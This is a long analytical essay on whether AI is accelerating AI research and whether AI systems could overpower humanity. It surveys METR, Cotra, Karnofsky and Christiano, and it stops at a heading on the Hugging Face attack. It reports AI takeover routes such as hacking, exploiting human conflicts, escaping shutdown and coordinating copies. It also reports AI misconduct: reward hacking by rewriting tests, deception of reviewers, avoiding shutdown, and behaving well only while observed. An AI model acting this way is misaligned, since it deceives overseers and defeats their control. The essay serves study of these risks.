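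The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches the threshold when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

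METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI or by relying on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It also says it may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index misses part of AI's growing effect on real work.

Progress has also jumped like this before without a feedback loop. The public index sped up about as much in April 2024, around the time companies were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. AI was probably doing little of the research then, since the amount of code each Anthropic engineer produced stayed constant until 2025. METR compares recent progress with a period that starts in March 2024, so it has not counted the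 same jump twice. But a new training method nearly doubled the pace once, and outsiders cannot rule out that something similar contributed this time.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's figures on its own work are more dramatic than METR's. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstated the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In September it said its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise that work and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, extended that trend and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do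 nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Such an extrapolation is weak evidence of how fast research would go. If Claude took over 90 per cent of the research but people took as long as ever to do the rest, the company could work at most ten times as fast as before, however fast Claude became. The last tasks left to people are also likely to be the hardest, because a company gives its AI the easy ones first.

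In informal Slack polls and interviews by METR, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. METR's study of software engineers had found an uplift of no more than 1.2, though METR thought that figure was too low. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It called the new reports hard to interpret too. The doubling within a few months is perhaps more informative than the level, because someone who exaggerates by the same factor each time will still report the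 trend correctly.

OpenAI published similar figures on 18 November. By October its agents were working a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62 per cent more than in September. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once. Of 28 researchers asked, 27 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer who used a model from 2024.

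All that activity has not obviously made OpenAI's models improve much faster. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is about 1.17 times Epoch's own figure of 14 points a year for the public frontier since late 2024, compared with METR's 1.9 for Anthropic.

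The two ratios are not strictly comparable. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas OpenAI's figure compares the company with an industry-wide trend that covers some of the same period. An average over more than a year would also hide an acceleration that began in the summer, when OpenAI's use of agents rose sharply. The companies may also really differ. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before either report, guessed that Anthropic's internal models sped up engineering more than OpenAI's did and that Anthropic was somewhat better at using them. But if AI were already doubling the pace of research wherever companies used it heavily, OpenAI's scores should have risen faster than they did. Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents have improved only slowly at long tasks is also evidence against such a doubling.

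According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the researchers who worked on the first and largest stage of training developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people must check closely before running it on a large scale. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage for long.

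### From twice as fast to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion from METR's report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted text.

Her argument begins with the two sources of progress, better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to supply half. Computing power has not grown faster, so in the time that used to bring one unit of progress, it still supplies half a unit. For total progress to double to two units, methods must now supply one and a half, three times as much as before. If methods had supplied two thirds of the total, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to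 allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about how much of it AI caused.

To find better methods, researchers need both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, in a standard economic formula (called Cobb–Douglas):

research progress = √labour × √computing power for experiments

Doing research two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour (2<sup>2</sup> to 3<sup>2</sup>). Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. That brings her estimate for today to perhaps ten times as much labour, though she says it could be substantially more or less. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually help less, because ten people rarely get ten times as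 much done.

Cotra notes that this fits surprisingly well with the 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. But the result depends heavily on the first number. The table shows what her formulas give for lower estimates of the pace, if methods previously supplied half of all progress and without the adjustment for ideas running out.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Speed at which methods improve | Labour needed |
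|---|---|---|
| 1.17 (OpenAI's index against Epoch's) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.4 (METR's result with all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 (AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration) | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 (METR's overall judgement) | 3 times | 9 times |

Cotra's formulas do agree with one earlier estimate. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up engineering by a factor of 1.6, but AI progress as a whole by only about 1.15. In Cotra's formulas, an overall pace of 1.15 implies 1.7 times as much labour, which is close to the 1.6 estimated for engineering.

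OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people does as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6). In Cotra's formula, the answer about computing power implies a multiple of about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7). Both are close to the top row of the table and far from ten. The question was hypothetical, and staff may have assumed they could fall back on older agents, which would make the multiples too low. Even so, the answers make it doubtful that AI had sped up researchers at both companies tenfold.

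### Chips, data and experiments

The most common objection to the intelligence explosion is that researchers who work ten times as fast still have to wait for their experiments. Under Cotra's own formula, research speeds up only 1.4-fold (√2) if AI becomes twice as good while the number of chips stays the same. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2<sup>(1/*r*) − ½</sup> times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if *r* is above 2, rather than 1. At Forethought's central estimate of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last instead of 0.89 times. Whether an estimate of *r* already allows for scarce computing power therefore matters as much as the estimate's value.

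Even this formula may overestimate how much AI speeds up research, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If testing a method requires training a large model for a month, more or cleverer researchers can't get the result in a day.

The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can test an idea on a small model first, stop a hopeless run early and write code that gets more out of each chip. AI companies are also still buying chips rapidly, so the supply for experiments can grow. But AI agents run on chips too, so giving them more leaves fewer for experiments.

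METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back within twelve months. This is the best reply anyone has given to the objection, because METR saw the company's internal figures. But METR was not confident in its final assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so nobody else can review it. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned of many potential bottlenecks and said it expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity.

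A lack of data could make it hard to train AI in research taste, the ability to judge which directions are worth pursuing. AI can invent and check endless new programming and mathematics problems for its own training, but it has no similar supply of examples of research taste, because it may take months of expensive work to find out whether a direction was worthwhile. Human checking can also be a bottleneck, as complaints about "AI slop" suggest. When agents produce more code and results, people have more to review, unless they trust the agents enough to skip the review.

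Physical trials matter less at this stage because AI research experiments run on computers. A feedback loop confined to software could run for some time without a laboratory. But developing better chips would mean waiting for factories, and medical research would mean waiting for patients. An explosion in software might therefore produce an AI that was extremely capable at research well before it changed the physical world much.

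### Superintelligence within a year

Finally, Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound. Better AI would make researchers faster at building still better AI, so a tenfold gain in labour now would soon lead to a much larger one. If that happens, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

How quickly it would happen depends on how much the pace rises with each bit of progress. Suppose that Anthropic now moves twice as fast as before, and that it has to make as much progress as would have taken ten years at the old rate, an arbitrary amount. If the pace never rises again, this takes five years. If the pace rises to three times the old rate after the first tenth of that progress, four times after the second, and so on, it takes about two years. If the pace doubles after each tenth, the first takes six months, the next three months and the next six weeks, and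 all ten take just under twelve months.

It would all happen within a year only under the last assumption, and METR's published figures can't show whether that assumption is true. The 1.9 is an average for the year since October 2025. A one-off improvement that made research permanently faster would produce the same average as a pace that was still rising. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further, and the jump in self-reported productivity from about 6-fold to 12-fold suggests the same. In Cotra's formulas, however, that jump would raise the overall pace only from about 1.7 to 2.2, because labour is only one input to progress.

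Nobody knows how many years away superintelligence would be at the old pace of research, either. Ten could be too many or far too few, especially for abilities that benchmarks measure badly, such as choosing what to work on. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company. For AI to greatly outperform the best humans at nearly everything, the acceleration also has to spread to work that nobody can grade automatically, and so far there is little evidence that it has.

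Mowshowitz found the report less surprising than many of its readers did, since staff at the AI companies had been warning for some time that they were seeing this. He also thought METR could publish only the weaker part of its case. He may be right, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its models are improving. That analysis would be most useful if it gave the pace for each quarter separately, because a self-reinforcing loop would make improvement faster each quarter.

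## Whether AI could overpower all of humanity

Faster AI research frightens people mainly because it might produce AI that could win a conflict with all of humanity. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, is only about whether AI could win, not whether it would try. He asked readers to assume that people keep building AI systems that can plan and do research as well as humans, and that these systems work together to overthrow humanity. By "defeat" he meant that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

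Karnofsky started there because very few things are capable of ending civilisation. He thinks people who are about to build one should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous. But something capable of great harm can still be unlikely to cause it. The nuclear powers could already kill a large part of humanity, yet Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at only 1 in 1,000.

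Karnofsky's argument has four premises:

1. AI with roughly human abilities is enough. It need not be superintelligent.
2. The computing power used to train such an AI can afterwards run a vast number of copies.
3. The copies can coordinate, earn money and acquire resources that people can't easily take away.
4. A conflict with an opponent of that size would threaten civilisation.

"Human abilities" here means being able to do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. No current system can do this, but some evidence suggests that AI is quickly getting closer. In his November lectures, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test that uses freelance jobs of about ten hours each. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that AI systems did under 2 per cent of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and now do about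 40 per cent. An AI that could do all of them might still be unable to run a secret organisation for years, which is closer to what Karnofsky's scenario requires.

### How many copies one training run could support

Raising and educating a human engineer takes more than twenty years, but once a company has trained an AI engineer, it can run another copy as soon as it has the chips. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the machines that trained the AI can run many copies at once.

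Karnofsky took his figures from Cotra's biological anchors report and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. He put training at 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and running one copy at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second:

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

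Developers rarely publish the figures needed to update this, so the new rows in the table use assumed round numbers. They use 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for training a leading model in 2026, which is a plausible order of magnitude. The computation needed to run a model depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it produces. By a common rule of thumb, each token takes two operations for every parameter (adjustable number) the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. Nobody knows how many tokens a second would match a person's work. People speak at three or four tokens a second, but models that reason in steps produce far more tokens than appear in their final answers.

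| Training | Running one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP (Karnofsky) | 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second | About 300 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10 tokens a second, 100 billion parameters | About 16 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 100 tokens a second, 100 billion parameters | About 1.6 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 100 tokens a second, 1 trillion parameters | About 160,000 |

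The answer falls by a factor of 20 to 2,000. The lowest result is roughly the number of people employed by one very large technology company, although copies don't sleep and could each work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

All the new rows start from a thousandth of the training that Karnofsky assumed. This is awkward for people who expect human-level AI within a year or two, because the sooner it arrives, the less computing power its developer will have had for training it, and the fewer copies the machines that trained it can run at first. Karnofsky likewise said that a later date would make his numbers larger.

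The starting population could grow. Karnofsky expected the copies to pay for more hardware with the money they made and to find ways to run more copies on the same chips. Growing from 160,000 to 300 million takes eleven doublings, or five and a half years at one doubling every six months, though an intelligence explosion would shorten that. Companies also run their products on many chips that were not part of any one training run.

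Readers of the Cold Takes essay on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether a developer could afford to run the copies, because a company that had spent 99 per cent of its budget on training would have little left. The reply there was that a developer who had raised money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once the project worked. That seems right, since companies already spend heavily on running much less capable AI.

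Another reader pointed out that copying an AI takes little compute only if the finished model doesn't change. An AI that had to keep learning while it worked might repeatedly need a large part of the compute used to train it. Patel regards the inability to learn on the job as the main weakness of today's models, so copies that could do everything a remote worker does may need much more compute to run than assumed in the table.

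### How copies might become a power

Karnofsky thinks each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, programmer or financial trader, and that together they could build a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. He doesn't work out how quickly they could do this. Multiplying the number of copies by a programmer's salary would overstate their income, because wages would fall if hundreds of millions of extra programmers entered the market at once.

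If a company runs a million copies, their earnings would also belong to the company, just as a factory's profits belong to its owner. Premise 3 follows from premise 2 only if the copies control resources themselves. Karnofsky suggests in general terms that they might deceive their owners about what they were doing, or win over people who would hold property for them. Those people might act out of greed or fear, or because they believed that AI would win anyway.

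He expects companies to put AIs into offices, vehicles, robots and weapons because it's profitable, so the AIs would gain most of their access without deceiving anyone. In his scenario, they behave well until they have an opportunity to act together, because isolated attacks would fail. He compares them to a population that doesn't rise up against its government until it sees a real chance of winning.

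Karnofsky sees another danger if people are more careful and run only a few human-level AIs. Much of the world's computing power would then be free, and any AI that escaped could copy itself onto it. He borrows a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman to describe this, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An argument that finds danger in both many AIs and few deserves some suspicion, because it seems that nothing could count against it, but the two cases do need different precautions. People would have to prevent every escape if there were few AIs, and prevent a large number of systems from turning on them together if there were many.

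To support the last premise, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most readers would be alarmed. AI copies would be easier to stop than those people, because they would run in buildings that humans own, guard and supply with electricity, while the people would have their own power stations and factories beyond the reach of anyone on Earth. But AI copies would also have more access, because humans would have given them the work of writing software and managing companies.

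### One brilliant system or millions of ordinary ones

Earlier writers mostly expected AI to overpower humanity by being far cleverer than people. By Karnofsky's account, Bostrom imagined such a system improving itself, breaking into software around the world, manipulating people, making a fortune and inventing cheap weapons that could overpower armies. It would plan better than any human and avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop.

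Both scenarios end with AI overpowering humanity, but they rest on different assumptions. Bostrom's depends on how much a mind can achieve by thinking alone. If developing a decisive weapon takes ten years of trial and error, a brilliant designer may save some of those years but probably not all. Karnofsky's requires no invention beyond the ability of ordinary experts, but it needs enormous numbers of chips and close cooperation between AI systems. Limits on computing power would therefore do more to prevent his scenario than Bostrom's.

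Karnofsky's scenario should also give people more warning, since hundreds of millions of copies need a lot of hardware and electricity, while a single system that planned well enough might give none. His essay was meant to persuade people who find superintelligence far-fetched, and it is the better argument for them because they need only accept that AIs could have human-level skills and exist in large numbers.

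### Christiano's account

Christiano gave the second of his three lectures, listed by the AI Safety Foundation (2026) as "Staying in control of self-improving AI", on 10 November 2026. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thought there could be billions of AI systems within four years, all better than the best humans at everything and thinking far faster. He based this on progress since 2018. He saw no sign that progress would slow in those four years, and thought it reasonably likely to continue for another ten years.

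Christiano calls something a takeover only if anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a single person trying to stop the US military. He thinks AI could gain an advantage over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

The evidence is strongest for hacking. BetaKit reports that Christiano thinks current systems are already good at complex attacks on businesses and governments, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can attack a real company without anyone asking them to. Hacking also matters for the other three areas, because so much money, communication and machinery depend on software. But an AI that breaks into a system may not keep control of it, because the owners can disconnect machines, restore old copies of their data or go back to working by hand, at considerable cost.

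Christiano expects AI to exploit existing political conflicts. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI system working against a company or government could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". The AI could offer each side in a dispute help against the other, and both might accept. It wouldn't have to persuade people to support the end of human rule.

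The Spanish conquest of Mexico supports Christiano's claim that a newcomer can win by using existing quarrels. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with only about 500 soldiers and overthrew the Aztec empire two years later, with the help of tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. Better weapons alone would hardly have been enough. But Cortés could recruit from the Aztecs' many enemies, while AI would need people willing to side with machines.

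Robots and new weapons are more speculative advantages for AI. AI could take over robots and other physical infrastructure only after people had built them, so this advantage grows as the economy automates. New weapons would require laboratories, materials and tests. Christiano thinks better AI could reduce these obstacles. According to Patel, he also argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that humans would have very little chance against. Nobody has built such a system yet, so it is hard to check how well skills learned in simulations would work in the physical world.

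The speed of the change is important to his case. According to Gibbs, he described AI going from moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. That would leave people little time to learn from small failures before they faced large ones. If the change took ten years, governments could secure their computers, limit what AI was allowed to control and practise shutting it down.

His most alarming forecast is about a smaller event than Karnofsky's. A superintelligence that could overthrow the US government would be extremely dangerous, but overthrowing it would not defeat every other country. Some of them have nuclear weapons, and they would have seen the US government fall. But an AI that controlled the US government could use its armed forces and much of the world's computing power against them.

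### Why shutting it down could be hard

Today's leading AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, most of which are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. This gives people a very large advantage in any open conflict. Karnofsky accepts that if everyone could see that AI was trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are. His scenario therefore depends on the AIs first finding somewhere safe to run, or hiding what they are doing until it is too late.

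Christiano focuses on whether people would agree that they had to act. "An AI system can create confusion about what is happening," he said in the lecture that Gibbs covers. If a government tried to shut AI down, the public might not know whether AI had gone wrong or whether the government or the technology companies were abusing it. Each explanation would have supporters even if AI did nothing to promote it.

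But governments can sometimes act despite confusion. On 11 September 2001, the American authorities ordered every civilian aircraft in the country to land while they had little idea who was attacking or how many more planes were involved. The airspace was almost clear within about three hours. They could do this because they already had the authority, the pilots were used to obeying them, and everyone expected to fly again within days. Governments have no comparable system for AI, but they could build one.

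Switching off AI for long would also be much more disruptive, because hospitals, banks and armies might depend on it by the time it was powerful enough to be a threat. BetaKit reports Christiano's point that a person, company or country that stops using AI takes a risk if its rivals keep using it. A general who distrusts the AI that runs his air defences may still prefer it to having no air defences. This applies less to a new model that only its developer uses, so the best time to shut down a dangerous AI is probably before it is released.

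A national shutdown could be useless if someone had stolen the model. A trained model is a set of numbers, and anyone who steals them can run the model elsewhere. Christiano thinks the leading companies are not secure enough to prevent this. Mowshowitz thinks it looks impossible to protect a widely used model from a determined state, because copies are running in data centres across much of the world. He sees at least some chance of protecting a model that a company keeps to itself. If another country had the model, stopping at home would leave that country ahead. Gibbs reports that Christiano considers this one of the most likely ways to reach an extremely bad situation.

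People also disagree about how much a single failure could grow. Christiano argues that humanity could struggle to recover from something like the Hugging Face attack if a far more capable model carried it out. A company might be unable to afford to undo the damage, or might not survive trying. Mowshowitz agrees that this could happen but says many people probably doubt it. He describes several ways it could end better. For example, the AI might stop seeking further control once it got the test score it was pursuing, or people might notice the problem while it was still easy to reverse.

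Those who expect people to notice an AI trying to seize power have a plausible case, because nearly everyone would want to stop it. A forum reader made this point against Karnofsky's comparison with civil wars, in which large groups of people want the rebels to win. The reader conceded that humanity often fails to cooperate even on problems that threaten everyone. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that rebellions can turn into open fighting very quickly once people see a chance to win.

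Christiano concludes that companies should slow down now, before they need to. He thinks it may already be true that "our brakes are not good enough". This dispute has become so important in practice because someone who thinks a shutdown would be easy has much less reason to accept a slowdown.

### Whether intelligence brings power

A common objection is that intelligence doesn't guarantee power. Few presidents or generals are the most intelligent people in their countries, and a brilliant mathematician can't escape prison just by being intelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should worry about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence as such. They think humans can keep deciding how much power to give AI by restricting what a system is allowed to do, monitoring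 its behavior and making sure people can stop it.

Karnofsky's argument holds up better against this objection than Bostrom's, because it doesn't assume that intelligence alone leads to power. Humans came to dominate chimpanzees because they could build up knowledge over generations and cooperate in huge numbers, not because any one person was clever enough to do it. A person alone in a forest without tools is in serious trouble. This counts against the idea that one very clever machine would automatically rule the world, but millions of copies that shared what they learned would have the same advantages as humans.

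Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that humans still control what AI is permitted to do. They expect businesses to avoid AI that they can't control, since its mistakes would cost them money. That is a good reason to think that careless and unreliable systems won't get much power. But this incentive offers less protection against the AI in Karnofsky's scenario, which works well and makes money until it can win, because its good record of ordinary work would persuade people to trust it with more.

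Pinker's doubts about the scale of intelligence lead to a related objection. If every intelligent system is good at some things and bad at others, an AI might be superhuman at mathematics and hacking but poor at judging people or running a factory. A takeover would need many abilities at once, so one bad weakness could ruin it. But if models' scores on different tests mostly rise and fall together, as the research Alexander cited in his reply to Pinker suggests, an AI that is excellent at hacking will probably be good at planning as well.

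But that research compares test scores, and no test covers long campaigns against intelligent opponents. The models' real weaknesses may be in abilities that no benchmark measures. A model could also be better than all earlier models at everything and still be much worse than people at something essential. Alexander's evidence makes a lasting weakness less likely, but a takeover within a year or two could still fail because of a temporary one.

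Pinker's argument about experiments is harder to answer. An AI cannot work out from first principles how a particular general will react to a threat or whether a new machine will break in the rain. Millions of copies can run independent experiments at the same time, but they can't make a slow one finish sooner.

### Bodies and supply chains

AI also depends on people for physical work, so an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably stop working soon afterwards. The chips it runs on come from factories that rely on thousands of suppliers, and data centres need people to replace broken parts, cool the machines and keep the electricity on.

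Karnofsky answers that AI can act through people and machines. It could pay people who didn't know whom they were working for, or operate robots and military equipment remotely. Many leaders have never fired a weapon or repaired a power line, yet they control armies and power stations because other people follow their orders. The analogy is only partly fair, because leaders have that power through people accepting their authority, whereas AI would first have to win such authority or hide that it was giving the orders.

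AI's lack of hands therefore counts most strongly against sudden extinction. An AI that depended on human workers would have a reason to keep them alive until robots could replace them, and building enough robots would probably take years. A takeover could happen sooner, because people could keep the power stations running after losing control of how the electricity was used. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term. That view doesn't rule out people losing control and surviving, so Marcus may disagree less with Christiano than the headlines suggest.

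### Defenders with AI of their own

If a dangerous AI attacked, banks, armies and AI companies could use their own AI systems to find weaknesses, repair software and track the attacker. These institutions would start with nearly all the chips, money and legal authority. An escaped AI with a few thousand copies could hardly defeat millions of equally capable copies that obeyed their owners, unless it found a weapon that was much easier to use than to defend against.

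Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about technology, but he thinks it fails if AIs as a group have different goals from humans and are willing to work together. The AIs that people rely on for defense would then join the attack, or at least fail to prevent it. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, his interview with Patel, Shulman similarly argues that many safety plans rely on one AI to police another, and that these plans would fail if all the systems aimed to take over and could act at the same moment.

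Readers of Karnofsky's essay asked why AIs built by different companies for different purposes would share the goal of overpowering humanity, any more than people share goals. Even a small difference in goals might make powerful systems compete. They might also distrust each other, since an AI that could deceive humans could deceive another AI. Any system invited to join a plot could report it to its owner, so a plot among thousands of different systems would have to avoid betrayal by every one of them.

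The answer in the forum discussion was that nobody knows, but that AIs from very similar training processes may resemble each other more than they resemble humans. This is most convincing for copies of a single model. They have the same parameters, so if one would betray its owner under certain conditions, the rest probably would too. The resemblance is weaker between models from rival companies, though those companies use similar methods and train on much of the same text.

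Competition between AIs might not save humans. One reader noted that human wars have sometimes benefited animals, but humans still decide what happens to the animals afterwards. The same reader thought that fierce early competition could at least give people time to react before any one system had beaten the others.

An AI takeover would be harder if many companies used very different AI systems than if a single model ran most of the economy. It would also be harder if only a few systems were disloyal. Karnofsky's scenario becomes plausible if a very large share of AI systems turn against people in the same way at about the same time, and whether they do depends on what their training has taught them to pursue.

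## Why an AI system might turn against human control

Companies train AI systems to do what people want, so it seems peculiar that people could end up fighting their own software. Christiano raised this puzzle himself in the first of his November lectures, then argued that the conflict has already begun on a small scale. The case for expecting it to get worse has four premises:

1. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, which may not be the behaviour the developers intended.
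2. Companies are building systems that pursue goals over long periods.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after a shutdown.
4. A capable system may behave well while people are watching and differently when they aren't.

None of these requires a machine that is conscious or hates people. Here, a system pursues a goal if it keeps adjusting its actions to bring about some outcome, as a chess program does when it plays to win.

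### How training can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty programs. Each program comes with a set of tests, and the model earns a point if the repaired program passes them all. The company wants software that works, but the model can earn the point either by fixing the fault or by rewriting the tests so that anything passes. Either way, training adjusts the model's parameters so that it does the same thing more often. AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model earns points in a way nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

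The obvious remedy is to penalise cheating. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and that a model loses a point if they catch it and gains one if they don't. Cheating then earns more than honesty, on average, if

(1 − *q*) − *q* > *p*, which means *q* < (1 − *p*) ÷ 2

Inspectors have to catch 5 per cent of cheating to remove its advantage on a task that the model can do honestly nine times out of ten, but half of it on a task that the model can't do at all. A heavier penalty lowers both thresholds, but it also increases what the model gains by hiding its cheating. The numbers are illustrative, but Christiano says that real models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

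Cheating on a test is very different from seizing power, and a good score doesn't reveal what a model has learned. It may have learned to aim for working software, its users' approval or the score itself, and these aims produce the same behaviour until they conflict. Training on one task can also change how a model behaves on others, in ways developers didn't expect. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen* describes how Owain Evans, of the research group Truthful AI, trained a language model on a narrow task and found that it began to praise dictators and offer malicious advice. Evans calls this "emergent misalignment". His team ran the training as an experiment, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong.

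### Why a goal might lead to a grab for power

Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that pursue goals for a long time, since an agent that gave up at the first obstacle couldn't finish a month-long project. But Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that doing long tasks on request is different from having aims of one's own. The reviewer thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things.

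The same reviewer concedes that a later Anthropic result suggests this might be starting to happen. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74 per cent of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, but 3 per cent of the time when told that a good grade would. They acted as if they wanted to protect the author, though they may just have been imitating a kind human grader.

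Certain intermediate steps help a system achieve almost any goal, a pattern Bostrom called "instrumental convergence". In an example from Stuart Russell, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Money, information and computing power are also useful for nearly any goal. Power isn't itself a goal for the model that aims for a high test score, but control of the grading computer would let it set any score. Mowshowitz argues that if a task is hard enough, taking over the grading process becomes the best option, and that a system might then compromise the whole company to keep anyone from noticing.

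Instrumental convergence describes what would help an AI system reach its goals, but a system won't necessarily do everything that would help. Most people don't rob banks, even though many would be richer if they did and got away with it. An AI might have a goal that is easy to satisfy, or it might have learned rules that it won't break. Because of instrumental convergence, a system without such limits would be dangerous, but that doesn't show that AI systems will lack them.

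### Good behaviour under observation

An AI that would misbehave if it could get away with it has a reason to behave well during tests. Karnofsky wrote in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, on Cold Takes, that he expected some warning signs before a disaster, but that they could easily be confusing and ambiguous while companies were rushing to build and sell more powerful systems.

Researchers have now recorded some of the signs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. METR also analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour and found deception in about 25 of them. In five, the agent did something that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. All 44 were cases where something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common deception is in ordinary use. Anthropic documented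 an agent that considered how a human reviewer would react, then widened a confidence interval so that its cheated result would "look plausible".

Researchers also test models in invented situations. Soares told Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that models have tried to avoid being shut down, though in "somewhat contrived lab conditions". Such tests can show that a model is able to do something alarming, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

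Staged tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that newer models are more aware of being evaluated, and that this awareness is increasing fairly rapidly. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse if the test reads like a story in which the machine turns on its makers. The most informative evidence of 2026 therefore comes from outside staged tests.

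### The attack on Hugging Face

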